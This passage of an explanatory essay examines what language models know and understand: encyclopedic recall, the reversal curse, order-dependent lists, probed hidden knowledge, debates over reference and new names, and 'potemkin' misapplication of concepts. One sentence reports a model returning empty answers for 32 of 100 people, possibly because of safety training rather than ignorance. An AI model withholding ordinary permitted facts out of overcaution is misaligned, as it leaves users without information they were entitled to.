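Very few claims contradict the evidence, but the undecided claims are hard to interpret. Saeed and Razniewski take them mostly as a sign that the model has knowledge beyond what Wikipedia covers. This is right in one of their examples, where Wikipedia supported only four of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and the selected sites supported five of the other six. But an invented detail about an obscure person would usually be undecided too, because nobody publishes a denial of a claim that nobody has made. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper about the project's website, Saeed and Razniewski concede that the evidence cannot separate obscure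 knowledge from plausible invention. The low share of refuted claims is therefore a poor measure of how often the model made something up.

On the much-edited subjects, only 2.6 per cent of three-word sequences in the articles overlapped with Wikipedia's, compared with 7.9 per cent for Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI produced with a language model. Wikipedia supported 79.1 per cent of Grokipedia's claims, a smaller share than for GPT-5-mini's articles. The different wording is evidence that GPT-5-mini was not copying out stored pages, but only weak evidence that it did more than paraphrase.

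The three models also covered very different subjects. When Saeed and Razniewski compared the first 120,000 articles from each, only 7.3 per cent of all the subjects appeared in all three collections. They doubt that chance explains this, because *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) had found that changing the starting subject made about as little difference as rerunning the same model. However, a model might still have been able to write about a subject missing from its collection, since each run stopped while subjects were still waiting.

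None of these checks measures what the articles leave out. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models to state every fact they could about each of 500 subjects from Wikipedia. They ran the models in September and October 2026. For each subject, they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents as a reference. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's facts that the model's statements cover.

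| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 34.9% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score, 0.378 out of a possible 1. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). No model recovered more than 35 per cent of the facts in the reference.

Such low recall partly reflects how readily a model answers. When Giordano and Razniewski let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reason for longer before answering, its recall rose from 17.2 to 30.6 per cent, but its precision fell from 70.8 to 54.2 per cent. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, possibly because of safety training rather than ignorance. The scores also need to be compared with a real encyclopedia's, since a Wikipedia article would presumably miss many of the facts in the 20 other documents too, because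 its editors leave most details out on purpose. Newer models tend to do better. On an earlier version of the test, scores rose unevenly from 0.192 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.507 for GPT-5.5.

A real encyclopedia has a clear advantage with things that do not exist. It has no entry for the Valdora Strait, for example, because Giordano and Razniewski made it up. They asked three models about 100 such inventions. GPT-5.4 stated supposed facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

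### Facts that work in one direction

A database that contains the triple "Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer" can answer both who Cruise's mother is and who Pfeiffer's son is. Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models often answer only one of these questions, a failure they named the reversal curse. GPT-4 was right 79 per cent of the time when asked to name a celebrity's parent, but only 33 per cent of the time when given the parent and asked for the celebrity. They also trained models on invented facts, such as who composed a fictitious piece of music, and found that a model trained on a fact in one order could not produce it in the other.

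The training procedure offers a simple explanation. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Training on it makes the model assign a higher value to

*P*(Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Tom Cruise's mother is).

To answer the reverse question, the model needs a high value for

*P*(Tom Cruise | Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is).

If few sentences in the corpus start with Pfeiffer and go on to Cruise, training does little to raise the second value. Someone could still find the answer by asking the model to name each known person's mother until it answered Pfeiffer. But a model that produces text from left to right does not carry out this search when asked about Pfeiffer.

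*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the usual shorthand for the curse, in which a model learns "A is B" and fails on "B is A", can mislead. Reversing a fact can require changing the relation as well as swapping the names, so that "mother of" becomes "child of". Some statements have no valid reversal. For example, a model that learns that all dolphins are mammals should not conclude that all mammals are dolphins.

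Two findings suggest that models do understand that a mother's son has her as his mother. Berglund and colleagues found that a model can reverse a fact when the fact is in its prompt. If someone types the sentence about Cruise and then asks who Pfeiffer's son is, the model can connect the two names in either direction. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled experiments to separate the order of the training data from the meaning of the relations. It attributes the failure to order and finds that models grasp what the reverse of a relation means. When the training data contained facts in both orders, accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical.

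Training on both orders is therefore one remedy. Another is to use a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Such models are less sensitive to the order in which a fact is stated.

Printed reference works also have a reversal curse. The article on Cruise may name his mother, but without an index, a reader who has only her name doesn't know which article to open. Similarly, a dictionary is of little use to someone who has a definition and wants the word. Once readers have the page open, they can use the fact in either direction, much as a model can use a sentence in its prompt. In this respect, a model's trained weights are more like a printed book without an index than a database.

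### Lists that depend on where they begin

Many relations have more than one correct answer. Germany has 16 states, and a database can list them in any order. In *The Canonical Order Problem*, Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) asked models to produce 37 such lists, ranging from the six Nobel Prize categories to 267 popes. For each list, they identified the order in which people usually write it, such as alphabetical for the German states and chronological for the popes. They then wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue.

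The table gives average F1 scores, as percentages, for two of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Short lists have fewer than 15 items and long lists more than 50.

| Start of the answer | 12B, short | 12B, long | 27B, short | 27B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.5 | 80.9 | 86.4 | 85.1 |
| First item in the usual order | 92.2 | 82.6 | 89.7 | 83.4 |
| One random item | 90.1 | 72.8 | 88.6 | 81.6 |
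| Several items, shuffled | 84.7 | 48.2 | 83.9 | 57.5 |

The 12-billion-parameter model usually lists all 16 German states in alphabetical order. When it continues a list that starts with nine of them in random order, it tends to leave out Bremen. Whether the same weights produce a complete list therefore depends on how the list starts.

Schrader and colleagues also examined the model's intermediate layers, the successive stages of its computation, by converting the representations at each layer into a ranking of possible next words. After the model wrote "Mercury" in a list of planets, the other seven planets rose towards the top of the ranking in the middle layers, and later layers sorted them into the usual order. In a list of Formula One world champions, some drivers the model left out had ranked high during its computation, but never first. The model had evidently linked these drivers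 to the title, but never selected them because of the way it produces a list one item at a time.

Schrader and colleagues conclude that models do not organise facts the way knowledge bases or people do. The contrast with knowledge bases is well supported, but the contrast with people is more doubtful, because people also depend on the order in which they learned a list. Most adults can easily recite the months in calendar order but have to stop and think to name them alphabetically, and nobody takes this to mean that they lack the concept of a month.

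### Rare facts and better questions

An encyclopedia's entry on a village football ground is as easy to read as its entry on Wembley Stadium. A model's answers, however, get worse as the subject becomes more obscure, as the fall in supported claims from one link to six links from Vannevar Bush suggests. *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) reports a similar weakness when a model with 24 billion parameters filled in a knowledge base without consulting any documents. Its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.95 for the countries that border a given country, 0.53 for the cities where people died, 0.37 for the winners of awards and 0.23 for the capacities of venues. The model often confused a venue with a larger one of the same name in the same city, and its capacity figure had to be within 5 per cent of the correct one.

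A low score doesn't always mean that the fact is missing from the weights. When Bui and colleagues asked the model for a country's neighbours, it scored 0.27. When they told it to go through the eastern, western, southern and northern borders in turn before answering, it scored 0.98 on the same countries. Part of the gain came from easier formatting, since the simple prompt required the model to recall the countries and print them in a strict format at the same time. Splitting the request also helped with awards. The model scored 0.00 when asked for all the winners of an award at once, and 0.25, which is still poor, when asked about different periods separately.

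A reader who misses a fact in an encyclopedia by looking in the wrong place can still check every page to find out whether it's there. Nobody can try every possible prompt on a model, so its failure to give a fact shows only that this way of asking didn't work.

### Answers that never come out

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model represents internally but does not state. They put about 1,700 questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a singer's record label or a book's author. Each model answered each question 1,000 times. They added the correct answer to the list if the model had not produced it, and then measured how well the model ranked correct answers above wrong ones:

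*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer).

An answer's score can come from the model's output, such as the probability that it would write that answer. It can also come from a probe, which Gekhman and colleagues trained on other questions to tell correct answers from wrong ones using the model's internal representations. If the probe gives a higher *K* than any score based on the output does, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

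They illustrate this with the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The list had two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. When the answers were ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "BMW" came first, "Volvo" came second, ahead of three wrong answers, and "Volvo Buses" came last, so *K* was 3/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, for a *K* of 8/8, even though the model had not written "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

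Across all the questions, the probe's *K* was on average 40 per cent higher than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57 per cent for Google's Gemma 2 and 14 per cent for Meta's Llama 3. In about 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

These results show that counting correct answers underestimates the information in a model, but "knowledge" may be too strong a word for what the probe detects. The probe receives each candidate answer along with the question, so its task is closer to recognising a name than to recalling it. The bus example should also be compared with a corpus baseline, because a program that looked for words shared with the question would also rank "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" first. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest raised the models' average accuracy only from 21.2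 to 23.7 per cent.

### What a bad memory proves

These failures make a language model a poor substitute for a database. They do not settle whether it has concepts, because a person may understand kinship and still be unable to name any film star's mother. Gaps in recall are also expected in a model too small to hold its corpus.

The reversal curse is evidence against the claim that a model has a single representation of Mary Lee Pfeiffer that includes her relation to Cruise and serves every question about her. A model with such a representation should be able to name both Cruise's mother and Pfeiffer's son. Its failure to do so suggests that training attached the fact to Cruise's name and not to hers. But this failure concerns one fact about two people. The model still seems to understand what mothers and sons are, since it can apply the relation in either direction to a sentence in its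 prompt. A more serious problem for the view that models have concepts is that models can define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

A knowledge base can also serve as a standard for how a model organizes concepts, not only for how many facts it can reproduce. In *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) compared 21 language models with Wikidata, where volunteer editors record how things are related. Other researchers had already turned these relations into vectors, with related items close together. Christiansen and colleagues took 20,000 common English words and collected a vector for each from a language model and another from Wikidata. They used 16,000 of the words to find the rotation and scaling that best fitted the model's vectors onto Wikidata's, then applied the same transformation to the other 4,000.

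With the best model, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the correct Wikidata item was among the 50 nearest for more than 60 per cent of these words. Random guessing would succeed for 1.25 per cent (50 out of 4,000). Words with a single meaning matched better than words with four or more. But the fit was far from exact and depended heavily on how the Wikidata vectors were made. For one of Meta's models, 53 per cent of common words passed the same test with one set of vectors and 20 per cent with another. The version of the paper listed by the NeurIPS conference has a more cautious title, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization*.

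Static word vectors also place related words close together, so a good match with Wikidata could come from simple word statistics. The effect of model size is harder to explain that way. Christiansen and colleagues tested six Pythia models, all trained on the same corpus, and found that the fit with Wikidata tended to improve with size under every method they tried. The larger models had therefore extracted more of Wikidata's arrangement from the same text. They were not trained on Wikidata's network itself, although their corpus contained many sentences stating the same relations. The match concerns words that were already common in the corpus, and a model might reproduce their arrangement without being able to fit a new word into it.

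## A library or a librarian: using new names for new things

A librarian can make up a name for something and start using it, whereas a library contains only the names already used in its books. Language models also make up names when users ask for them. Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that this is a problem for the view that a model is a kind of library.

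Lederman and Mahowald call that view bibliotechnism, from the Greek words for "book" and "skill". The view comes from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who in articles from 2022 onwards described language models as a cultural technology, a tool for passing on what people know, like the library or the printing press. The writer Ted Chiang likened prompting a model to searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling from what follows. Lederman and Mahowald add a second claim to Gopnik's position, that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

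Gopnik restated her view in *Science* with a political scientist, a statistician and a sociologist. Their paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), calls the discussion of models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". It compares models with markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, as well as with writing and print. A follow-up, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a category error to regard models as self-motivated agents in the making. The wider comparison weakens the objection that models produce new things, since a market can settle on a price that no trader had in mind without anyone concluding that the market has beliefs.

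### How a new sentence inherits its meaning

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because the biographer means him. The word also refers to him in a printed copy of the biography and in a photocopy that a faulty machine made by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's meaning basic and the copies' meaning derivative. By their definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning. A copy gets its meaning through a causal chain leading back to an original. If bibliotechnism is right, any meaning in a model's output must be derivative.

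This is hard to reconcile with the fact that models constantly write new sentences, which have no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald work up to an answer through simpler programs. One picks single words at random from a corpus and prints them in a row. Each word is a copy, so "Shakespeare" in the output still refers to Shakespeare. But the row as a whole means nothing, even if by a huge coincidence it reads "Shakespeare was born in 1564", just as sand blown by the wind into the shape of a sentence means nothing.

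Another program replaces each name in a sentence with a random name from the corpus. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it means something. "Plato" comes from one text and the rest from another, but they form a coherent sentence because the program reliably keeps the grammar of its input.

A grammatical sentence can still be nonsense, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald therefore suggest that language models pass on a different property, intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible if somebody could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Their rough test of whether a model's output depends on this property in the right way is that a model trained on intelligible text should reliably produce intelligible text,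 and one trained on gibberish should produce gibberish. They think current models pass. On this view, a new sentence can get its words from individual originals and its coherence from the corpus as a whole.

This answers the objection from novelty well, for false sentences as well as true ones. It doesn't explain how a model stays intelligible. The model could use concept representations or a huge stock of shallow patterns, and its sentences would inherit their meaning either way.

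### Names that no author has used

New names are harder to explain than new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald told GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts from which they could guess who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, attacked the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre, although presumably nobody in the corpus had called him that.

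A very simple program could also produce true statements about Marion Starlight, by replacing the names in an encyclopedia article on Robespierre with invented names from a list. The example is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 did anything a library with a search-and-replace function could not do.

Lederman and Mahowald's second task has no such shortcut. A model has to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name parts of it and then describe the picture using those names. They report no trial of this task and assume that models can do it. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that establishing how reliably models do so would take much more work.

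Suppose that a model draws a house with a crooked chimney, names the chimney Plim and writes, "Plim leans to the left." The argument then goes as follows:

1. If bibliotechnism is true, a word in the model's output refers to something only if it inherits its reference from people.
2. "Plim" refers to the chimney, since "Plim leans to the left" is true or false depending on how that chimney leans.
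3. Nobody who wrote the corpus used "Plim" for this chimney, because it did not exist until the model drew it.
4. So "Plim" does not inherit its reference from the corpus.
5. Nor does it inherit its reference from the developers, the people who rated the model's answers in training, the user or a reader.
6. So bibliotechnism is false.

Lederman and Mahowald do not claim to have proved the fifth step. They also have some sympathy for rejecting the second step and saying that most of a model's text has meaning but "Plim" does not refer to anything. The drawback is that a sentence which seems perfectly meaningful would then have no meaning.

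### Beliefs as good explanations

Lederman and Mahowald use a standard theory of naming from the philosopher Saul Kripke, under which a speaker who introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular thing. If models have intentions, a model can name its chimney just as a person would. Whether models have intentions depends on what an intention is. According to interpretationism, developed by Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well.

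A good explanation, in this sense, predicts accurately in a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. Saying that an apple fell because it wanted to is easy but predicts nothing, because nobody can tell when an apple wants to fall except by watching it. Saying that a person wants coffee does predict things, such as that they will not want another cup after drinking several. Lederman and Mahowald think that some interpretationists will treat language models like the coffee drinker. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks about Lu, the model may answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation in terms of weights and training data would be correct but far too complicated to use. Supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history predicts most of the answer at once.

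They do not try to prove interpretationism, and they call the new names only "some evidence" that models have beliefs and intentions as interpretationists understand them. Beliefs and intentions in this sense do not require consciousness, intelligence or any particular structure inside the system, and on many theories spiders and fish have them. A model can have beliefs even if it sometimes makes things up, but not if it contradicts itself on every subject. Someone fooled by ELIZA for an hour would still be wrong to think it had beliefs, because a description of its simple rules would predict its mistakes better than attributing beliefs to it would.

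Interpretationism is hard to reconcile with Block's verdict that his conversation machine has the intelligence of a toaster. The machine responds sensibly for an hour, but its list of conversations is too long for anyone to use to predict what it will print next. Predicting its responses from beliefs and desires would be far easier, so an interpretationist has reason to credit the machine with them. Anyone who agrees with Block should therefore be wary of the theory. Because belief in this sense depends only on behaviour, a model could also have beliefs without having any concept representations.

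### Users, readers and descriptions

The user is the obvious source of the reference of "Plim". Someone who asks a model to name the parts of a picture has arguably accepted in advance whatever names it produces. Similarly, a vehicle registry accepts in advance the number plates its computer issues, so a new plate identifies a car even though the computer intended nothing.

Lederman and Mahowald reply by imagining a case with no user. A program that prints random words happens to produce their prompt, and a model responds with a new name. They think the name would still refer. A bibliotechnist need not agree, especially since, on Lederman and Mahowald's own account, the random prompt means no more than the words in the sand. They object in a similar way to relying on the developers' intentions. If one team built a model to measure the probability of sentences and another built the same model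 as a chatbot, it would be odd for only the chatbot's words to have meaning.

Perhaps "Plim" refers to the chimney only once a person reads the text and adopts the name. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have developed a theory that a text's meaning depends on what a reader could learn from it. This suits the comparison with a library, whose books are of no use until somebody reads them. Lederman and Mahowald consider the theory the most promising option for bibliotechnists who accept that the new names refer, but they worry that it would count too many things as meaningful. If frogs evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounded like "rain", an English speaker could use the croak to forecast the weather, but the frogs would not have said anything in English.

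A bibliotechnist could also extend Lederman and Mahowald's own defence. If the model writes that it will call the crooked chimney Plim, the words "crooked" and "chimney" already have inherited meanings, and the new name can abbreviate them. The corpus contains many passages in which somebody names a thing and then uses the name. If a model can inherit the coherence of sentences from the corpus, it may also inherit this practice. Lederman and Mahowald would presumably answer that introducing an abbreviation also takes an intention. The bibliotechnist's reply still weakens the argument, but it requires accepting that the library can follow a human practice in new cases, which ordinary libraries cannot do.

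### Reference through history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word's history can connect it to the world, whatever its user knows. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would lack this connection, so they would say nothing about anyone.

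A model that trained on Luke's sentence would also have learned the word from that community. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the model's lack of experience doesn't prevent it from referring, and that what matters is whether it belongs to the community, which they leave open. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) emphasizes Kripke's requirement that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen had already answered this objection, arguing that children use names successfully with at most an implicit intention of this kind, and that a model should not have to meet a higher standard.

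They end with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and learns to converse through a text screen, his only contact with the world. Most people would accept that his words refer to things outside the chamber. The example is a good reply to the claim that reference requires senses, but Izzy is human, and nobody doubts that he can have intentions.

History explains "Peano" better than it explains "Plim", which has no history. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) offer an account that might cover both. They raise Harnad's symbol grounding problem for the vectors inside a model, and they agree with Floridi and colleagues that adding images does not solve it. In their account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution or learning gave it the function of carrying that information. For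 example, some neurons in the visual cortex represent edges because natural selection favoured them for detecting edges. When they fire without an edge, they misrepresent the scene.

A text-only model can meet the first condition through testimony, as most people do with enriched uranium. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to the stage of training in which people rate the model's answers. If raters reward true answers, training favours internal states that help produce them, and success depends on how the world is. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough, especially in narrow domains such as board games. They do not infer that models understand language or have minds, and they suspect that what models represent may not match human concepts. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects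 the approach altogether because he regards grounding as something living organisms achieve through encounters with the world that matter to them.

A function that evolution or training has selected can apply to new cases. The neurons respond to edges nobody has seen before, and a model might similarly have learned to track whatever a new name stands for. If so, "Plim" could refer to the chimney because of the model's training, even though the name is new. But somebody would have to show that training produced such a function.

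### Observations that would favour each side

Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that models not trained on human ratings can use new names about as well as models that are. If they could not, that would support Coelho Mollo and Millière's emphasis on ratings. Researchers could also run the tasks on models whose whole corpus they can search, to check that nobody had used the new name there before.

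The guessing game can be used to look for a settled intention. Suppose a model begins its answer by saying only that Marion Starlight was born in the 18th century, which fits a vast number of people. An experimenter could stop the model there, ask who the person is, and repeat the question many times from the same text. If the model named Robespierre nearly every time, and other models that were given only the description did not, it had probably chosen him before writing about him. A mixture of names would suggest that it was making up the person as it went along. A probe might also find Robespierre in the model's representations at that stage. If replacing him with Danton in those representations changed the later facts to match, even people who reject interpretationism would have evidence of something like an intention.

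A system that combines a model with external memory could name a file, save its notes there and later use the name to find them, all before any person had seen the name. This would count against the idea that a name needs a human reader to be useful, though a bibliotechnist could point out that ordinary software has long done the same with temporary files.

For the drawing, the most useful evidence would be whether the model answers unfamiliar questions consistently. An experimenter could ask which way Plim leans in a mirror image, or what would touch it if the roof were higher. Correct answers across many such changes would support the view that the model keeps track of what the name stands for. If the model identified Plim as the chimney but then used the name for the door, that would count against this view.

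## Defining a concept and applying it

A dictionary can define a haiku as a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables, but it cannot write a haiku or tell whether a given poem is one. Somebody who understands the definition can do both. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) had language models define 32 concepts and then use them. The models often misapplied a concept they had just defined correctly.

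### Keystones and potemkins

A teacher can't ask a student to judge every poem, so the teacher asks a few questions and infers the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a single well-chosen question will expose the mistake.

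"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, into valid and invalid. Only one interpretation is correct. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only with the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the whole keystone set correctly but has a wrong interpretation, and each piece of text that it sorts wrongly is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were fake settlements. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, a model may pass an exam designed for people without understanding the concept.

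In the main experiment, the keystone for each concept was a single request for a definition. This is a weak choice, because students memorise definitions for exams without being able to apply them, and by the paper's own criterion a question that such a student can answer is not a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this, saying that one might not trust a student who recites the quadratic formula until they have used it a few times. They therefore also tried requiring correct answers to some classification questions in addition to the definition. Models that passed this harder test did only modestly better on ten further questions.

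### Classifying, generating and editing

Twelve of the concepts were literary, such as haiku, analogy and paradox. Nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. The seven models were from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

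In the classification task, a model had to say whether something was an example of a concept. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Economics doctoral students supplied the games. For the biases, the researchers used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias.

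In the generation task, a model had to produce an example that met extra conditions. In one case, it had to write an example about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". In the editing task, it had to change something so that the result did or did not fit the concept, for instance by filling a gap in a poem or adding a line of dialogue to a Reddit post. The researchers graded the literary answers, a program graded the answers about games, and psychologists graded those about biases.

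The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time, or in 211 of 224 cases. When the definition was correct, their overall failure rates, which the paper calls potemkin rates, were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The first figure is easy to misread. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, and Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers so that guessing would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5 per cent of the answers were wrong. (The conference version prints 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but its figures for the seven models average 0.55.)

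The following table gives plain percentages of wrong answers. The rows for the three subjects are averages over the seven models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Overall, as published | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

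The models were good at writing examples of biases but poor at spotting biases in Reddit posts. In game theory, they were much better at recognising examples than at producing them. The tasks themselves probably account for some of this. In one post, a young man worries because his girlfriend guards her phone, and the psychologists had to decide whether he was showing naive cynicism, the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. Reasonable people could disagree about that. Questions about the games have definite answers, but to produce an example, a model might have to fill a three-by-three table with payoffs so that exactly four outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Most people who understand Pareto optimality would need paper and several attempts to do this.

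Nobody gave people the same test. Mancoridis and colleagues consider whether people would fail it too, and reply with examples of errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. But they picked those examples to make this point, so the examples don't show how often people would make mistakes. The psychologists' votes on the Reddit posts could have provided a rough human score, based on how often one psychologist agreed with the other two.

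### A failed rhyme

In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the missing last word of the third line in a four-line ABAB poem. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out", as "about" does. GPT-4o wrote "soft", but when asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

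Rhyme may be an unfair test, because a model trained on text has to infer sounds from spelling, and "cough" and "tough" look as if they should rhyme. The model doesn't usually receive separate letters either, because software has already grouped them into tokens. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (Liao and Shi, 2026) describes probes trained to tell from a model's representations whether two words rhyme. The rhyming pairs all differed in their last three letters, so that the probes couldn't rely on shared endings. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best probes were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for probes trained on random numbers. Putting slashes between the letters, so that the model processed them one by one, raised the best result for Llama 3 8B from 80.7 to 85.4 per cent. These models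 therefore represent a good deal about sound, but imperfectly, partly because of how software splits up words.

A model could therefore understand a rhyme scheme and still fail to follow it because it doesn't know which words rhyme. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) provides some evidence for this from Modern Greek. Language models working alone identified rhymes with at most 54 per cent accuracy, and almost none of the poems they wrote were valid. When a program based on pronunciation rules checked each poem and the model revised it, 73.1 per cent of the poems were valid.

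But ignorance of sounds doesn't explain "soft", because GPT-4o gave the right answer when asked about the two words directly. It also can't explain most of the failures in the wider test, because only four of the 32 concepts depend on sounds or syllables: the haiku, the Shakespearean sonnet, the slant rhyme and the anapest, a unit of poetic metre.

### Checking a model against itself

A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like the person who gives haiku eight syllables in the middle, or it might have no settled idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate prompt, they asked the same model whether each item was an example. They measured incoherence as the share of cases in which the model's answer disagreed with its original label, again doubled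 so that guessing would score 1. The average was 0.22, which means the two disagreed in 11 per cent of cases.

They then automated the search for potemkins, using questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Whenever a model answered one correctly, they had it write five more questions about the same concept and answer those. They also had it write a version of each answer with a subtle mistake. The model then graded each answer in a separate prompt, and was supposed to accept its own answers and reject the altered ones. On average, 31 per cent of the grades were wrong, which they doubled to give a failure rate of 0.62.

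In one example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then made up a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered that they were third cousins. When it had to grade this answer, Claude marked it wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate from this procedure a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and they count both as misunderstandings. If the model accepts its own wrong answer, the error goes uncounted. The argument assumes that every wrong grade comes from misunderstanding the concept, which is doubtful. They prompted the model to accept an answer only if the reasoning was also completely correct, so a model could reject a correct answer because it judged the explanation too strictly.

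The two measures also disagree about which models are better.

| Model | Incoherence | Failure rate in grading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself about its own examples far more often than most models, yet had the lowest failure rate in grading, so at least one of these measures must depend heavily on something other than how well a model understands concepts. Consistency also doesn't guarantee correct use, since DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself about its own examples but failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks.

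Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea, but they examined only the models' answers. GPT-4o could have had a single, accurate representation of how "out" and "soft" sound, and used it when asked about the words but not when completing the poem. Researchers would need probes and interventions to tell these explanations apart.

### The gap in newer models

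The potemkin study tested models that are now one or two generations old, so its percentages don't measure how current models perform. Studies from 2026 have found similar gaps using other tasks and some newer models.

*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) tested models on scientific questions that rest on a false assumption. The models could often recognise the fault when asked to look for one, but when given only the question, they answered it. In these cases, the model had the relevant knowledge but did not use it when answering. Adding a step in which the model first decides whether the question is sound improved the results.

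The gap between stating knowledge and applying it varies widely with the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared questions about what a character in a story knows with questions that require applying that information, such as what the character will do next. On one set of stories, a Llama model answered 99.4 per cent of the first kind correctly and 27.5 per cent of the second. The other models' gaps on these stories were at least 21 percentage points. On another set, the gaps were at most 8.5 points, and one model was slightly better at applying its knowledge than at stating it. Some interventions also narrowed the gap on the first set, which would be hard to explain if the models had only memorised the right words.

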